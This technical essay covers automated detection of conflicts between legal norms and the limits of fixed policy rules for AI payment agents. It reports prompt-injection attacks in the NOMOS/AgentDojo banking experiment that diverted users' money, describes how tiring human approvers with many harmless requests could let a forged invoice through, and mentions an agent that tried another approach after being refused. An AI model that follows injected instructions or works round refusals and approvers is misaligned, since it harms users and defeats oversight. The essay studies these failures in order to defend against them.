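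In the last row of the table, the act is keeping the records and the case is the records' age. The first norm forbids keeping them after 5 years and the second requires keeping them for 10 years, so the solver might return an age of 7 years. A solution is always a concrete case like this, which a lawyer can judge without reading formulas. If there is no solution, the two norms do not conflict in this way in any case the vocabulary can describe.

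The shared vocabulary needs the most care. If one programmer encodes "keep" and another encodes "erase" without a rule that the two exclude each other, the solver will allow a company to do both to the same record and miss the conflict. If the vocabulary merges "US persons" with the wider term in the Cuba regulations, the solver may wrongly exclude the subsidiary from those regulations.

### Conflicts among three norms

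Comparing norms two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose the subsidiary imports parts under these three norms:

- It must pay within 30 days of delivery.
- It must inspect the parts before it pays.
- It must not open the crates for 35 days, because they are in quarantine.

The subsidiary could comply with any two of these rules, but with all three it has no lawful day to pay. Without the quarantine, it could inspect on day 10 and pay on day 20. Without the inspection rule, it could pay on day 20 and open the crates on day 40. Without the deadline, it could inspect on day 40 and pay on day 50.

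For a solver, the three norms look like this:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const inspect Int)
(declare-const pay Int)
(assert (! (<= pay 30) :named deadline))
(assert (! (< inspect pay) :named inspect_first))
(assert (! (>= inspect 35) :named quarantine))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The solver returns "unsat", meaning that no pair of days satisfies all three norms. It then lists the norms that clash, known as an unsatisfiable core, which here includes all three. Checking by hand, a company with 40 norms would have to test 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and larger groups could still conflict.

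Some conflicts between norms depend on a fact about the world. In an example from Robaldo and Pozzato, drivers must pay £3 at a parking meter that accepts only cash. If the government then prohibits cash payments, drivers who park there have to break one of the two norms. The norms themselves are compatible, since drivers could comply with both at a meter that accepts cards. Finding this conflict requires a vocabulary that includes the means of payment, and somebody has to enter what the meter accepts.

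With more than two norms, the question in step 4 has to be broader. Let *A*(*x*) be the acts available to the company in case *x*, and let *B*<sub>i</sub>(*a*, *x*) mean that act *a* breaks norm *i*. The company has no lawful choice if

for every *a* in *A*(*x*), there is a norm *i* with *B*<sub>i</sub>(*a*, *x*).

This is harder to solve in general, because the solver has to rule out every act. For a payment, the list of acts is short, so a programmer can write out the condition for each one.

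The list must not include breaking a norm and accepting the consequences. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who sells a pretzel bakery that she has already signed over to a bank. When the solver checked whether she could hand over the bakery, it found that the two clauses about ownership clash. But when it checked whether the contract as a whole could run its course, it found a sequence of events in which the buyer pays on day 28, never receives the bakery and gets his money back on day 29. Likewise, if paying a fine counted as obeying a law, the solver would find hardly any conflicts between laws.

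### A payment to Cuba

Suppose the subsidiary also buys from a Cuban supplier, and the agent proposes to pay an €8,000 invoice. The US Cuban Assets Control Regulations forbid the payment unless OFAC, the US sanctions office, has licensed it. But the EU Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which include the main parts of the Cuba regulations.

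| | US Cuba regulations | EU Blocking Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Includes foreign companies that Americans own or control | Includes companies incorporated in the EU |
| Condition | Cuba or a Cuban national has an interest in the payment, and no licence covers it | A listed law forbids the payment, and the European Commission has not authorised compliance |
| Act | Paying | Refusing to pay in order to comply with the listed law |
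| Modality | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A programmer in a hurry might write the EU norm as "payments to Cuba are required". The solver would then report a conflict for every Cuban invoice, including one for goods that never arrived. The Blocking Statute does not require anyone to pay such an invoice. It prohibits refusing for one particular reason, so the reason has to be part of the act:

| What the subsidiary does | Breaks the US regulations? | Breaks the Blocking Statute? |
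|---|---|---|
| Pays without a licence | Yes | No |
| Refuses because of the US regulations | No | Yes |
| Refuses because the goods never arrived | No | No |
| Pays under a US licence | No | No |
| Refuses because of the US regulations, with the Commission's authorisation | No | No |

The subsidiary therefore has no lawful choice only if the supplier is Cuban, the company has no other reason to refuse, and it has neither a US licence nor an authorisation from the Commission. The solver would return this case. The Commission can grant an authorisation if disobeying the foreign law would seriously harm the company's interests or the EU's. Applying for an authorisation or a US licence is the most direct way to resolve the conflict, but either authority may refuse.

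### The Bank Melli case

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained how the prohibition works in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (C-124/20). Its Grand Chamber decided the case on 21 December 2021, according to the EU fundamental-rights agency's record, *CJEU Case C-124/20 / Judgment* (FRA, 2021). Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company, supplied services to an Iranian bank. After the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list in 2018, Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank early, without giving reasons or asking the Commission for authorisation.

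*Foreign sanctions*, a note by the law firm Elvinger Hoss, explains that one of the US laws in the annex forbids anyone to trade with listed persons, even outside the United States. The bank argued that Telekom had ended the contracts to comply with US law. Under German law, a legal act that violates a statutory prohibition is generally void, so if the bank was right, the contracts would still be in force.

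The first German court ordered Telekom to perform the contracts until the ordinary notice period ended, but accepted that Telekom could end them then. On appeal, a court in Hamburg referred the question to the EU Court. Polieri and Nazar report that Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court, was stricter and considered such a termination invalid unless the company could justify it by reasons other than US sanctions.

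The Court reached three main conclusions:

- The prohibition applies even if no US authority has ordered the company to do anything.
- A company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, the company has to prove that it was not.
- A national court may annul the termination, but has to consider whether this would harm the company disproportionately. The court should also take into account whether the company applied for an authorisation.

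The first conclusion matters for software because a policy engine with a list of embargoed countries refuses payments without any American official asking it to. The second conclusion makes the record of the decision important evidence.

### What the log reveals about the reason

The EU norm depends on the reason for refusing a payment, which a yes-or-no rule that refuses every payment to Cuba leaves out. The log may still contain that reason. The payment policy shown in code earlier refuses payments to countries on its "embargoed" list and records "embargo" as the reason. If the subsidiary copied that list from its American parent, its log would be strong evidence that it broke the Blocking Statute.

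Deleting the reason would not help much, because the company might then have to prove an innocent reason without any record of one. A genuine reason, such as a missing delivery record, is easier to prove if the system recorded it at the time.

Some refusals have several reasons. Suppose the goods never arrived and Cuba is also on the list. The company can replay the decision with the embargo rule removed:

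*f*(*r*, *P* without the embargo rule, *s*)

If the engine still doesn't allow the payment, another reason would have stopped it. This is useful evidence, but a court may also ask why the rule exists. If a rule about "commercial risk" stopped only payments to Cuban suppliers and allowed similar invoices from elsewhere, a judge could reasonably treat it as a pretext.

### Erasure and retention

A bank customer may ask the bank to erase personal data that it must keep under rules against money laundering. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased in certain situations, such as when the data are no longer needed for their original purpose. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive requires banks to keep identification documents and transaction records for five years after a business relationship ends.

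Let *t* be the number of years since a customer left. If the programmer encodes only these two duties, the solver will quickly find a conflict, such as a customer who left one year ago and asks the bank to erase everything. But Article 17(3) makes an exception where EU or national law requires the company to process the data. With *E*(*x*) for a valid request and *K*(*x*) for the duty to keep the data, the duty to erase becomes

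*E*(*x*) ∧ ¬*K*(*x*)

This condition and *K*(*x*) cannot both be true, so there is no conflict. The bank keeps the records while *t* is less than five. After that, the directive itself requires it to delete the personal data, unless national law provides for a longer period.

The exception must be as narrow in the code as it is in the law. It covers the records that the bank must keep, but not the customer's marketing preferences, so *K*(*x*) must depend on the kind of data. It also covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so if a US rule required the subsidiary to keep data that the GDPR required it to erase, the solver would find a conflict again. A separate exception for data needed in legal claims might cover some of those records.

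The Blocking Statute has no such exception for American law, because its purpose is to stop companies from obeying that law. The two cases look much the same when written as simple rules, and only the details of the legal texts make it possible to tell which one is a real conflict.

### Rules for deciding which norm wins

If no exception settles a conflict, lawyers have three traditional principles for choosing between norms. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, describe them by their Latin names:

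- *Lex specialis*: the more specific norm wins.
- *Lex superior*: the norm from the higher authority wins.
- *Lex posterior*: the newer norm wins.

These principles can conflict. If an older norm covers only payments to banks and a newer one covers all payments, the older norm prevails under the first principle and the newer one under the third. A programmer who includes both principles therefore needs a lawyer to determine which takes precedence.

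Defeasible logic puts such priorities into rules. A defeasible rule gives a conclusion that holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. For example:

*r*<sub>1</sub>: the invoice is due ⇒ pay it

*r*<sub>2</sub>: the supplier is blocked ⇒ don't pay it

*r*<sub>2</sub> > *r*<sub>1</sub>

If an invoice from a blocked supplier is due, both rules apply, but the last line makes *r*<sub>2</sub> stronger, so the conclusion is not to pay. Without that line, neither conclusion would follow. Reaching no conclusion is safer than choosing one arbitrarily, because the company can send the case to a person.

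None of this settles the Cuban payment, because the United States and the EU have no common higher authority, and neither lets the other's law override its own for being newer or more specific. Robaldo and Pozzato call a conflict irresolvable if neither norm is stronger than the other. The subsidiary's legal department could still choose which law the engine follows, but the subsidiary would then risk breaching the other.

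### Logics for obligations

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. If *O*(*a*) means that act *a* is obligatory, standard deontic logic includes the principle

*O*(*a*) → ¬*O*(¬*a*)

In words, if an act is obligatory, then not doing it is not obligatory. If one framework requires an act, *O*(*a*), and another requires not doing it, *O*(¬*a*), the first obligation implies that the second is false. The two norms then contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

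Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, demonstrated this problem with an example based on the GDPR. They gave a set of automatic theorem provers four statements:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. It must keep the data if it processes them lawfully, for example because of an agreement with a customer.
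4. It has processed some data unlawfully.

A person would conclude that the company must erase the data. Using standard deontic logic, the provers derived both that it must erase the data and that it must not. They also derived a duty to kill the boss, an absurd conclusion that Benzmüller and Parent had added as a test.

The second duty arises only because the company has broken the first, but in standard deontic logic the duty to keep the data still follows from what the company should have done. Benzmüller and Parent then used a dyadic deontic logic, which can express *O*(*b* | *a*), "*b* is obligatory given *a*". With it, the provers derived the duty to erase the data but neither of the other two. The norms in this example do not conflict, because the duty to keep the data applies only to lawful processing. A poor choice of logic can therefore produce false conflicts as well as absurd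 duties.

For real conflicts, researchers have developed conflict-tolerant deontic logics, in which *O*(*a*) and *O*(¬*a*) can both be true without implying every other statement. Robaldo and Pozzato object that most of these logics treat a conflict like any other consistent set of statements and so give no warning. Their system reports conflicts so that legislators can remove them. It also reports duties that circumstances make impossible to fulfil.

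They add that nobody should be punished for breaking a norm when obeying all of them was impossible. The subsidiary can't rely on this principle, even though it seems fair. A US regulator doesn't have to excuse a payment because EU law discouraged refusing it, and a German court doesn't have to excuse a refusal because of US law.

### Why "forbid overrides permit" hides the problem

A policy engine that follows the principle "forbid overrides permit" always reaches a decision. For the Cuban invoice, the US prohibition matches, so the engine refuses the payment. The log shows no error, and every replay gives the same result. But the subsidiary may have broken the Blocking Statute by refusing, because the principle doesn't resolve the conflict between the two laws.

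Cedar can't express the rule on the other side of the conflict, that a company *must* pay. Refusing every action satisfies any number of prohibitions, so an engine without such rules will never detect that a refusal is itself a breach.

The subsidiary could instead take Cuba off the list of embargoed countries and add a reason to hold the payment:

```
hold contains "US and EU law conflict" if "CU" in input.countries
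```

With this rule, the engine sends payments involving Cuba to a person unless another rule refuses them. The approver should be a lawyer who can apply for a licence or an authorisation, so the policy also has to check the approver's role for these payments. The colleague who phones suppliers about their bank accounts shouldn't be able to release them.

Holding the payment doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the Blocking Statute also covers compliance "by deliberate omission". Leaving the invoice in a queue for months could amount to refusing it, so the hold needs a deadline and somebody responsible for the decision. The lawyer should record the legal reason along with the answer, since a later court case may depend on it.

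### Cedar Analysis

Cedar is designed so that a solver can analyze whole sets of rules. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes open-source tools that translate the rules into formulas and compare the requests that two versions of a rule set allow. The new version can be equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each version allows requests the other doesn't.

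In AWS's example, a photo-sharing site lets owners see all their own photos and other people see only public ones. Someone splits this rule into two permissions and a prohibition on private photos. The new rules look equivalent, but the tool reports that they are less permissive. The prohibition overrides the owners' permission, so they can no longer see their own private photos. AWS fixes this by moving the condition about private photos into the permission for other people.

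The tools can also find a permission that a prohibition cancels completely. This check would miss most conflicts between frameworks, because their rules usually overlap only in part. If one rule permits payments to all approved suppliers and another forbids payments to Cuba, the permission still applies to approved suppliers elsewhere, so the check gives no warning.

Comparing two rule sets would be more useful. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves the correctness of five kinds of analysis, including one that tests whether a second set of rules allows everything the first allows. A company could write the payments that one framework requires as the first set and the payments that another framework permits as the second. If the test fails, the solver returns a payment that the first framework requires and the second doesn't permit. For the Blocking Statute, the company would also have to include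 the reason for a refusal, because that law doesn't simply require payment.

Torlak, who works at AWS, tried a demonstration tool on eight example applications from Cedar's developers. It found two issues in each of three applications, all redundant rules or rules that another rule made ineffective. The median time to solve a query was under 40 milliseconds. If the solver works correctly, the proofs guarantee that every reported difference is real and that the analysis misses none. They don't cover the translation of a law into Cedar, and none of the eight examples was a law.

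### Contracts and statutes

Khoja and colleagues come closer to legal text with ContractCheck, a tool for contracts in which one company buys another. A person translates each clause into a structured block, and the tool converts the blocks into formulas for a solver. If clauses conflict, the tool shows them side by side.

The researchers tested it on a German model contract of about 11,300 words, including both the German and English text. They planted five faults, and the tool found all five. In one, the contract set a minimum of €20,000 for any compensation but capped all compensation at 1% of the €1.8 million price, or €18,000, so the seller could never pay any compensation. In another, interest on the price began only after the last possible date for completing the sale.

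No check took longer than 0.03 seconds, so computing time is not an obstacle. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers chose the faults themselves and knew what their tool could check. The test also doesn't show how many faults lawyers would miss in ordinary contracts. The translation into blocks was manual, and a mistake in it could hide a conflict or create a false one.

Contracts are also easier to analyse than statutes because, as Khoja and colleagues point out, contracts of this kind are meant to settle everything in their own text and avoid relying on other law. By contrast, the Blocking Statute's annex refers to foreign laws, and the statute's effect on a contract depends on German law. A solver needs all of these laws before it can analyse the Cuban payment.

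López and Hildebrandt's review suggests that researchers had done little of this work on real law. It covers 46 studies that used formal methods to check business processes against regulations. Only 21 translated an actual regulatory document, and none claimed to have translated a whole law. In 41 of the 46, the translation required manual work. Only six considered what happens when a law changes, although a new law can create new conflicts.

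One study in the review checked real regulations for consistency. It translated six regulations from the EU's customs rules into formulas and tested them on seven sequences of events. Seven sequences can't rule out conflicts in other cases, but a solver could search every case that the formulas describe.

The review appeared in 2024, but its search ended in September 2017, so it doesn't cover translation with today's language models. A model may make the first draft much less work, but the draft would have the faults described in the previous section. A company could begin with the few norms that require or forbid payments and have a lawyer check each one against its source. It should run the solver again whenever one of those norms changes.

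## What fixed rules miss in new situations

A company can translate its policy correctly and remove every conflict, but its rules will still cover only the situations their authors had in mind. In a new situation, a payment decision can go wrong in four ways:

| Failure | Example | Engine's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen action | The Mexican supplier sends the subsidiary €3,000 by mistake and asks for it back. The agent's task covers only paying invoices. | Refuse |
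| Missed purpose | The supplier owes the subsidiary €25,000 for faulty parts and has just announced that it is closing. Its own invoice for €19,780 passes every check. | Allow |
| False record | A warehouse worker records 100 parts as delivered, but only 90 arrived. | Allow |
| Unsettled term | The policy says to pay suppliers only into "their own accounts". The supplier has sold its invoice to a finance company and asks the subsidiary to pay that company. | Depends on the vendor file |

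Under default deny, the engine refuses an unforeseen action even if it is legitimate, unless a broad permission covers it. If the engine refuses a legitimate €3,000 payment to a supplier, the supplier will ask about the missing money, and somebody will find the gap in the rules.

The supplier gets its money in both cases, so nobody is likely to complain about the missed purpose or the false record. A treasurer would probably have kept the €19,780 and set it against the €25,000, which a closed company may never pay, but the log shows only a payment that passed every check.

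### Open texture

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty at the edges of general terms. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car.

Better drafting can reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because nobody can foresee every combination of facts, and people haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't foreseen. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet, but may never have considered whether that matters more than letting a child play with a toy car. When a child brings one, somebody has to choose between them.

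A policy engine can only apply choices that people have already made. For the invoice that the supplier sold, it compares account numbers and allows payment to the finance company only if a clerk has listed that company's account under the supplier. Either way, nobody has decided whether the account counts as the supplier's own. The rule is meant to keep money from going to strangers, which is a reason to refuse, but once a company knows that a supplier has sold an invoice, paying the supplier may not settle the debt.

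Hart recognised that people can fix the meaning of a term in advance, but only by deciding some future cases blindly. This is usually worth it for a €20,000 limit, because a wrongly refused payment can go through the ordinary process. For "own accounts", it would be safer to define the clear cases and hold the rest.

Some instructions have hardly any clear cases. American Express plans to protect US cardholders when a registered AI agent buys the wrong thing. But under the terms in its *The next generation of commerce*, protection may not be available if the customer's intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", with "best" and "really nice" as examples. When an executive explained in Digital Commerce 360 (2026) which purchases the company would stand behind, his example was a request for green shoes, which anyone can check. The company would bear the cost of the mistakes it covers, so its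 terms are useful evidence of which instructions it expects to be able to verify.

In October 2026, American Express published a framework for recording a customer's instructions, such as the merchant and maximum budget, before an agent buys anything. It has no live integrations yet, according to ABC Money. A record like this would settle disputes over what the customer approved, but not over whether the agent met a subjective request, such as one for a "really nice" hotel.

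### Permitted purchases that add up

An allow-list shows where money went but, as Uchibeke acknowledges, not whether the person requesting the payment was entitled to it or whether the stated business purpose was real.

The software consultancy Thoughtworks argues that purchases can also fail to serve their purpose when combined. Ten purchases that the rules allow individually may together make a company dependent on a single supplier, spread its data across several services or create overlapping contracts.

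Suppose the subsidiary's agent buys ten software subscriptions on three-year contracts, at €1,500 a year each. The payments come to €15,000 this year, but the company has committed to paying €45,000 in total. A cumulative limit on payments would count only the €15,000. The engine could count the full commitment if the purchasing system recorded the length of each contract.

It is harder to write a rule against setting a bad precedent, for example by accepting a price increase that other suppliers then expect too. Experienced employees often know why a spending rule exists and when to make an exception, but Thoughtworks says companies have never written much of this down. It gives no cases or data to support the argument. Rules can cover some of the risks it lists, for example by capping one supplier's share of spending, but only if somebody thinks of the risk first.

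### The NOMOS banking experiment

Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo's banking tasks to measure how many attacks fixed rules stop and how much legitimate work they block. They combined 16 tasks with nine prompt-injection goals and ran each combination twice, for 288 attacked runs. They also ran each task three times without an attack.

AgentDojo has no written policy, so the researchers wrote one page themselves. NOMOS turned it into three rules:

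- The agent may pay only recipients whom the user named or who appear in the account's transaction history.
- It may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- It may change something only if the user asked for a change.

They compared these rules with other defences, using the same small open-weight model as the agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
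|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request to the model | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools that the task seems not to need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With NOMOS, the agent still tried to use the attacker's account or password in 122 of the 288 attacked runs, and the engine refused every attempt. The lack of successful attacks therefore doesn't depend on the agent ignoring them.

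In eight of the 288 runs, an attack still caused a payment the user hadn't asked for. The attacker told the agent to send them a payment that mentioned the account number of the user's recent dinner companion. The agent instead paid the companion or, in one run, somebody else from the transaction history. The policy allows payments to known recipients, and the rule about requested changes counts any such payment as requested. AgentDojo records these attacks as failures because the attacker got nothing, but the user lost money.

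The eight runs cost $710 in total. With a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, payments of this kind occurred in 11 of 140 runs and totaled $41,250. Of this, $40,000 came from four equal payments in a task where the user had only asked a question.

The rules also refused a genuine bill that the user had asked the agent to pay, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the file containing the bill. The engine can't distinguish such a number from one an attacker has planted. The subsidiary's vendor file avoids this problem for known suppliers because it holds their account numbers separately from their invoices. A new supplier's first invoice has to wait until somebody adds the supplier to the vendor file.

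Without an attack, the agent completed 38 of 48 runs with no defence and 34 with NOMOS. Only two refusals blocked a payment that the user wanted, both for this bill. A third stopped a refund that the agent was sending to the wrong account. The rest of the difference came from runs in which the engine refused nothing. With 16 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the change in completion rate runs from a loss of 20.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.1. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether the rules block almost no ordinary banking work or a fifth of it.

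The drop in task completion was much clearer on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, where completion when there was no attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users often ask the agent to open a link or message a channel that it has to find first, but the rules allow only targets the user named. Default deny therefore interferes less with paying known suppliers than with the work of an assistant that has to act on what it reads.

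Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could also get into the transaction history. An attacker who sends the account holder a small sum appears there as a known counterparty. The experiment didn't test this because AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions. A vendor file is safer, since receiving money from someone doesn't make them an approved supplier.

### The comparison with Progent

Progent also checks each tool call against fixed rules, but a language model writes new rules for each request. In Yu and colleagues' test, 16 attacks got past Progent. Nine came from a request to pay a bill "like last month", three from the request to pay the saved bill, and four from requests for refunds. None of these requests included the recipient's account number, so rules based on the request couldn't specify which account to pay.

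In these tasks, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker because its rule about recipients doesn't depend on how the user words the request. But for the user with the saved bill, it refused the real payment too.

The comparison probably favours NOMOS somewhat. Its developers wrote its banking policy for this benchmark themselves, while the small open-weight model wrote Progent's rules. Progent's developers had reported that with rules written by a model, only 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded and task completion fell by three points. NOMOS's 8.3-point lead over Progent in legitimate work could also be due to chance, because there were so few tasks.

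### What each remedy can reach

| Remedy | Unforeseen action | Missed purpose | False record | Unsettled term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Yes, if the engine holds the request instead of refusing it | Only if a rule holds the payment | Only if the approver uses another source | Yes, if a rule holds unclear cases |
| Trial run without enforcement | If the case comes up during the trial | Only if someone also reads the allowed payments | Rarely | If the case comes up and someone notices it |
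| Rule review after an exception | From the next case on | Only after someone discovers the mistake | Only after someone discovers the mistake | From the next case on |
| Anomaly detection | No, because the engine already refuses it | If the payment is unusual | If the payment is unusual | Rarely |
| Model judge | Can suggest which refusals a person should see | If the judge receives the relevant information | Not if it reads the same record | Can flag the case for a person |

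Escalation works well for the mistaken €3,000. The payment policy in code blocks any payment outside the agent's task, but the subsidiary could instead hold such payments when they go to an approved supplier's confirmed account. An employee could then return the money.

This may also discourage the agent from looking for a way round the rules. In an interview in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several of an agent's requests and said the agent then continued with another approach.

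Holding every payment for approval would in principle let a person catch a missed purpose too, but Thoughtworks objects that this would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. Thoughtworks recommends extra checks for new suppliers, long contracts, sensitive data and unusual buying patterns, and suggests that some irreversible actions may need approval whatever their value. The subsidiary could follow this advice by adding a few more reasons to hold a payment, but this only helps if the approvers notice what is wrong.

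### How well people review requests

Asking users to approve an agent's actions may not stop dangerous ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent, with one request per session replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share of dangerous commands caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A model judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

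Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with the judge. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so someone approving a real payment might be more careful. The testers missed most of the commands even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the result. Anthropic also found that its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of requests to run a command. Plans may need more changes, but people may also consider a few important questions more carefully than many small ones.

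Studies of hospital software also suggest that the number of alerts affects how people respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes UK research in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode them more often, and reported being less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and can't establish that the number of alerts caused these differences.

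Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe two possible mechanisms for alert fatigue. People may have too much to process, or they may stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. The subsidiary could reduce repeated alerts by recording that a supplier called Gomez is not the Gomez on a sanctions list, so that the same false match doesn't put every invoice from that supplier on hold.

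Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an approver who pays less attention as requests accumulate. The approver catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of the actions.

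More review made the system less safe here because Turan assumed that approvers tire in this way, so the figures don't predict how real people would perform. But they do illustrate a possible attack, in which somebody sends the subsidiary dozens of odd but harmless invoices followed by the forged one.

People can also miss a mistake because they misunderstand what they are approving. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but accidentally sent them $894 million, the whole outstanding principal. Three people had approved the transaction, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022). Another law firm, Cadwalader, explains that the bank's software sent payments outside the bank unless someone overrode the default. The approvers wrongly believed their settings had overridden it.

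A screen that showed the total about to leave the bank might have prevented the error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found a similar fault in 31 of them, where the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Approvers can also become overloaded without anyone noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that they may have stopped reviewing carefully long before a failure gets through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends breaks, rotations, audits and canaries (planted test cases), because these don't rely on a tired person's judgement at the time. The subsidiary could plant a forged invoice every month, with payment disabled, and count how many its approvers catch.

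### Trial runs and rule reviews

A trial run can expose unforeseen actions before anyone depends on the agent, but only if they happen during the trial. If a situation arises once in 1,000 payments, the chance that it doesn't occur in a trial of 500 payments is

(1 − 0.001)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 61%.

The company can find more cases by asking experienced employees which payments they remember as exceptions.

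Reviewing the rules after each exception works especially well for terms whose meaning is unsettled. Once the treasurer has decided whether to pay the finance company, the decision can become a rule for similar invoices. Hart thought people should deal with open texture in much the same way, by settling the question when a real case arises.

Reviews may gradually make the rules too permissive, because refused payments produce complaints and wrongly allowed ones usually don't. Yu and colleagues revised their banking policy once, after seeing legitimate tasks fail. The first version required the user to confirm each change separately, which AgentDojo's single-instruction tasks don't allow. The looser replacement required only that the user had asked for a change. The stricter rule would have stopped the payments to the dinner companion, but it would also have blocked legitimate payments.

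Claude Code users seem to react to repeated requests in a similar way. By June 2026, nearly half of its command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A review should therefore also include a sample of payments that the engine allowed.

### Anomaly detection and model judges

Anomaly detection compares a payment with earlier ones and flags it if it looks unusual. In the NOMOS experiment, it would probably have flagged four payments of $10,000 to one person, but perhaps not the smaller model's diverted payments, which averaged $89 per run. It would also miss the ten undelivered parts, because the supplier billed the usual amount for the recorded quantity. Thoughtworks warns that if an attacker has manipulated the agent's understanding of its task, the resulting payment may look normal to every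 conventional control. The engine should hold unusual payments rather than reject them, since some are legitimate.

A model judge can use information that no rule mentions. It could recommend holding the invoice, but only if it received both the supplier's closure announcement and the record of the €25,000 debt. The system's designers may not have thought to provide them.

Judges also misread what an instruction allows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the judge missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code didn't authorise overwriting its history. It is similarly unclear whether an instruction to pay everything due this week covers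 an invoice from a supplier that is closing.

The same judge blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If it performed equally well on 10,000 payments of which ten were harmful, it would flag about eight of the harmful ones and 40 legitimate ones. A person could properly examine those 48 payments, but not all 10,000. These rates come from programming work, though, and could be quite different for invoices.

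The judge wouldn't catch the ten missing parts, because it would read the same delivery record as the engine. An approver who looked only at that record would miss them too. The subsidiary needs a second source, such as a different employee who recounts a random sample of deliveries before the invoices are due.
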